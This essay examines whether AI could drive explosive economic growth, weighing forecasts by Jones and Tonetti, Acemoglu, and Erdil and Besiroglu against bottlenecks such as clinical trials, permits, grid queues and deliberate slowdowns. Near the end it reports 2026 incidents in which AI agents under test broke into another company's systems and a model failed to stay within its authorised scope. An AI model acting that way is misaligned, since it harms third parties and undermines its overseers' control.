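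Productivity may have started to pick up. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives another possible explanation, that firms were shedding surplus hours after an economic disruption. Output grew about as fast as before while firms added far fewer hours of work, but capital also grew more slowly, which would be odd if machines were replacing people on a large scale. The data company Haver Analytics, after correcting for taxes such as customs duties, finds no AI-driven fall in workers' share of income by early 2026.

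A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, objects that his tests use a small amount of fairly recent data and a very particular model of technological change. Another problem is that the tests extend old trends by a century. They would detect a gradual approach to a singularity, but the arrival of machines that could do most jobs might break every trend within a few years. So the tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way, but weaker evidence about whether one will come.

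### Two forecasts of modest gains

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much weak links have mattered. They find that machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people have, and that the main benefit of automation is to move tasks from people to the faster-improving machines. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost essentially all the productivity growth of the next 73 years. Productivity growth here excludes the effect of simply having more machines.

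In the model, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more, but it speeds up very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, equal to about two years of growth at 2% a year. By 2060 it is 19% higher, equal to about nine years. In one version of the model, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite. In another, people keep a few tasks forever and growth falls back to the rate at which people improve. The two versions look much the same for the first 75 years.

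The authors mark the draft "very preliminary" and expect its numbers to change. They used ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks machines do in each industry, and they call this the weakest part of the work. Their model takes its pace of automation from history, so it shows what follows if AI continues that pattern but doesn't rule out faster automation.

Acemoglu reached a smaller figure in 2024 by multiplying three numbers. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut costs in those tasks by about 14%. The product is 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The figure is small because he assumed that AI would take on few tasks, and it has little to do with slow steps. Binder complains that this assumption amounts to freezing the technology of 2023 for ten years.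 Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year. AI agents have since taken over much of the programming at some companies, so Acemoglu's assumption already looks too cautious for software, though it might still be about right for factories.

### If one task in twenty stays human

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much output could grow if people kept a fraction $f$ of all tasks and machines became unlimited in the rest. If freed workers move into the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

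$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity between tasks and is below 1.

| Share of tasks left to people | Rise in output if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 22-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 54-fold | 400-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 464-fold | 10,000-fold |

These ceilings are far higher than the 1.54 in the earlier table because people no longer spend time on tasks that machines can do. The middle column uses the value Demirer and colleagues inferred for stages of software development. That value is below the range Erdil and Besiroglu consider most plausible.

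They define explosive growth as growth above 30% a year. A hundredfold rise in output would meet that definition if automation took less than about 18 years. They admit that machines would be scarce at first, and estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also admit that $f$, the share of tasks left to people, might be large. If AI systems were so unreliable that people insisted on supervising them, a quarter of tasks might stay human, and with an elasticity of a third, output would rise only eightfold.

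Their second argument treats AI itself as a growing workforce. They estimate that the computing to replace one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could exceed 30% growth without any new technology. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. If a worker's job needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

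They assess nine objections to explosive growth in all and find none decisive. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also try to allow for bottlenecks nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since early farming, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing with output. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before growth rises tenfold again, though they lower this in their final judgement. A single bottleneck is weak evidence for the figure, but it is a useful reminder that a list of known slow steps may be incomplete.

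Binder's claim that production could grow 20-fold if people kept one task in twenty corresponds to the first column of the table. He is cautious in assuming nothing about substitution between tasks, but he does assume that freed workers can do the remaining work. That holds for jobs many people could learn in weeks, such as fitting cables or checking finished parts, and wages in those jobs would rise enough to attract the freed workers.

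Workers freed by automation can't quickly speed up a task that needs scarce skills. If the task were setting up a new chip process, and training someone to do it took ten years, a million former lorry drivers couldn't help for ten years. Nor can they help where only certain people have the authority to act, such as judges or building inspectors. Extra workers don't help at all when a step needs time more than labour, such as waiting for concrete to set.

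### Experiments that take as long as they take

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, so faster design could have saved at most two days. American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. The final trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. The main result rested on 196 cases.

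More money and more volunteers can shorten some of the wait. With twice as many volunteers, the trial would have reached 196 cases sooner. Manufacturers saved months by building production lines before they knew the results. But a trial of any size would have needed a year to show whether protection lasted that long.

For most drugs, the slow part is a larger share of the total. Suppose a drug takes four years to design, seven to test in people and one to approve. If AI made the design instant, the drug would still take eight years, so it would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. A company could test a hundred drugs at once and have a hundred times as many results after those eight years, but the second generation of drugs would still have to wait for those results, and the speed of a feedback loop depends on the time between generations. Aghion and colleagues make the same point about research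 in general. If some steps in producing ideas stay slow, automating the others may not lead to explosive growth.

Even optimists about AI accept that some steps cannot be sped up. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is only a tenfold speedup, even though he imagined systems that think much faster than people. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* responds to his idea of a "country of geniuses" by arguing that new ideas would still face barriers before anyone could use them.

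Clinical trials mostly slow improvements in people's abilities, since a drug or implant that makes engineers more capable has to pass them but a better milling machine does not. Machines also need slow tests, but engineers can often speed these up in ways that could not be used on patients. For example, chipmakers commonly run sample chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Under a standard assumption about how heat speeds up failure, this simulates about nine years of use at 55°C. The method works only for faults that heat brings on sooner.

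A fast-growing industry would also need less testing for durability. If machines only had to last a year or two, as in Binder's versions with cheap short-lived equipment, engineers wouldn't need to know how they performed after ten. Slow experiments also delay improvements to machines much more than they limit growth in the number of machines, because factories can keep copying the current design while engineers test its successor. If output doubled every year and each new design took two years to test, output would quadruple between one design and the next.

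### Permits and grid connections

A new factory or data centre usually needs several permits and a connection to the electricity grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took almost five years from applying for a grid connection to completion, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. The wait grew because far more projects were applying and grid operators had to study how each would affect the others, not because the equipment had become harder to install.

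Large electricity users now face similar queues. By late 2025, data centres and other large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, over twice the grid's record demand. Many of these requests were speculative, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Even Texas, long one of the easier American states to build in, had a pause on data-centre approvals in 2026.

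The effect of such waits on growth depends on whether they are delays or quotas. Suppose every application takes five years but officials can handle any number at once. Companies could then apply five years ahead, and the wait would postpone growth without slowing it afterwards. But an industry doubling every year would have to apply for 32 times its present size, and few utilities would build power lines based on that forecast. If officials can approve only a fixed amount each year, the industry can grow by only that amount each year, as the factory complex did once its imports ran short.

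AI could help officials study applications, which would raise the quota, but it couldn't shorten a legally required 60-day public comment period. Companies can also avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI did this at its Memphis data centre in 2024, and environmental groups objected that its gas turbines had no air-pollution permits. The county approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025.

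One state's rules may matter less than they seem to. Binder argues that if a state regulates robots heavily, companies will build next door and the more permissive state will collect the profits. This is plausible for a robot factory, which can go almost anywhere with power and roads, but less so for a port, mine or transmission line, which has to go where the coast, ore or customers are.

### Choosing to go slowly

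Governments or companies might also hold back deliberately. Binder doubts this could last, and applies his argument about states to countries as well. If the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots, and there would always be a reward for breaking the agreement.

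Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion from history, that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery to protect its lead in the industrial revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up on the restrictions. They expect controlling AI to be more like controlling nuclear weapons, where the incentives to cheat are strong, than like controlling nuclear power.

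Nuclear weapons are a less discouraging example. Eighty years after the first one, only nine countries have them. If the aim was to keep every country from having them, it failed, but limiting automated industry to a similar degree would change who grew and when. Bans on starting pregnancies with edited embryos have also held up in most countries, although the rewards for breaking them are much smaller.

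The pauses of 2026 are the first real evidence about AI. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

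So companies in an intense race did stop, at some loss to themselves, though no law forced them to. But each company was responding to trouble with its own systems, and its rivals kept releasing models. The completed pauses were also short. If AI's time horizon doubles about every four months, a two-week pause delays it by roughly an eighth of a doubling.

In February 2026, under pressure from competition, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised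 never to "stifle" AI.

A government that wanted to enforce a slowdown would have some advantages. Binder notes that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government briefly placed export controls on it, so officials can act quickly. Large training runs also need huge data centres, which depend on chips from a few factories and lithography machines from a single company. The same bottlenecks could slow growth by accident. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such control to get harder over time, because better software and cheaper chips keep reducing the computing that a given AI system needs. Steelworks and robot factories would still be much harder to hide than AI training.
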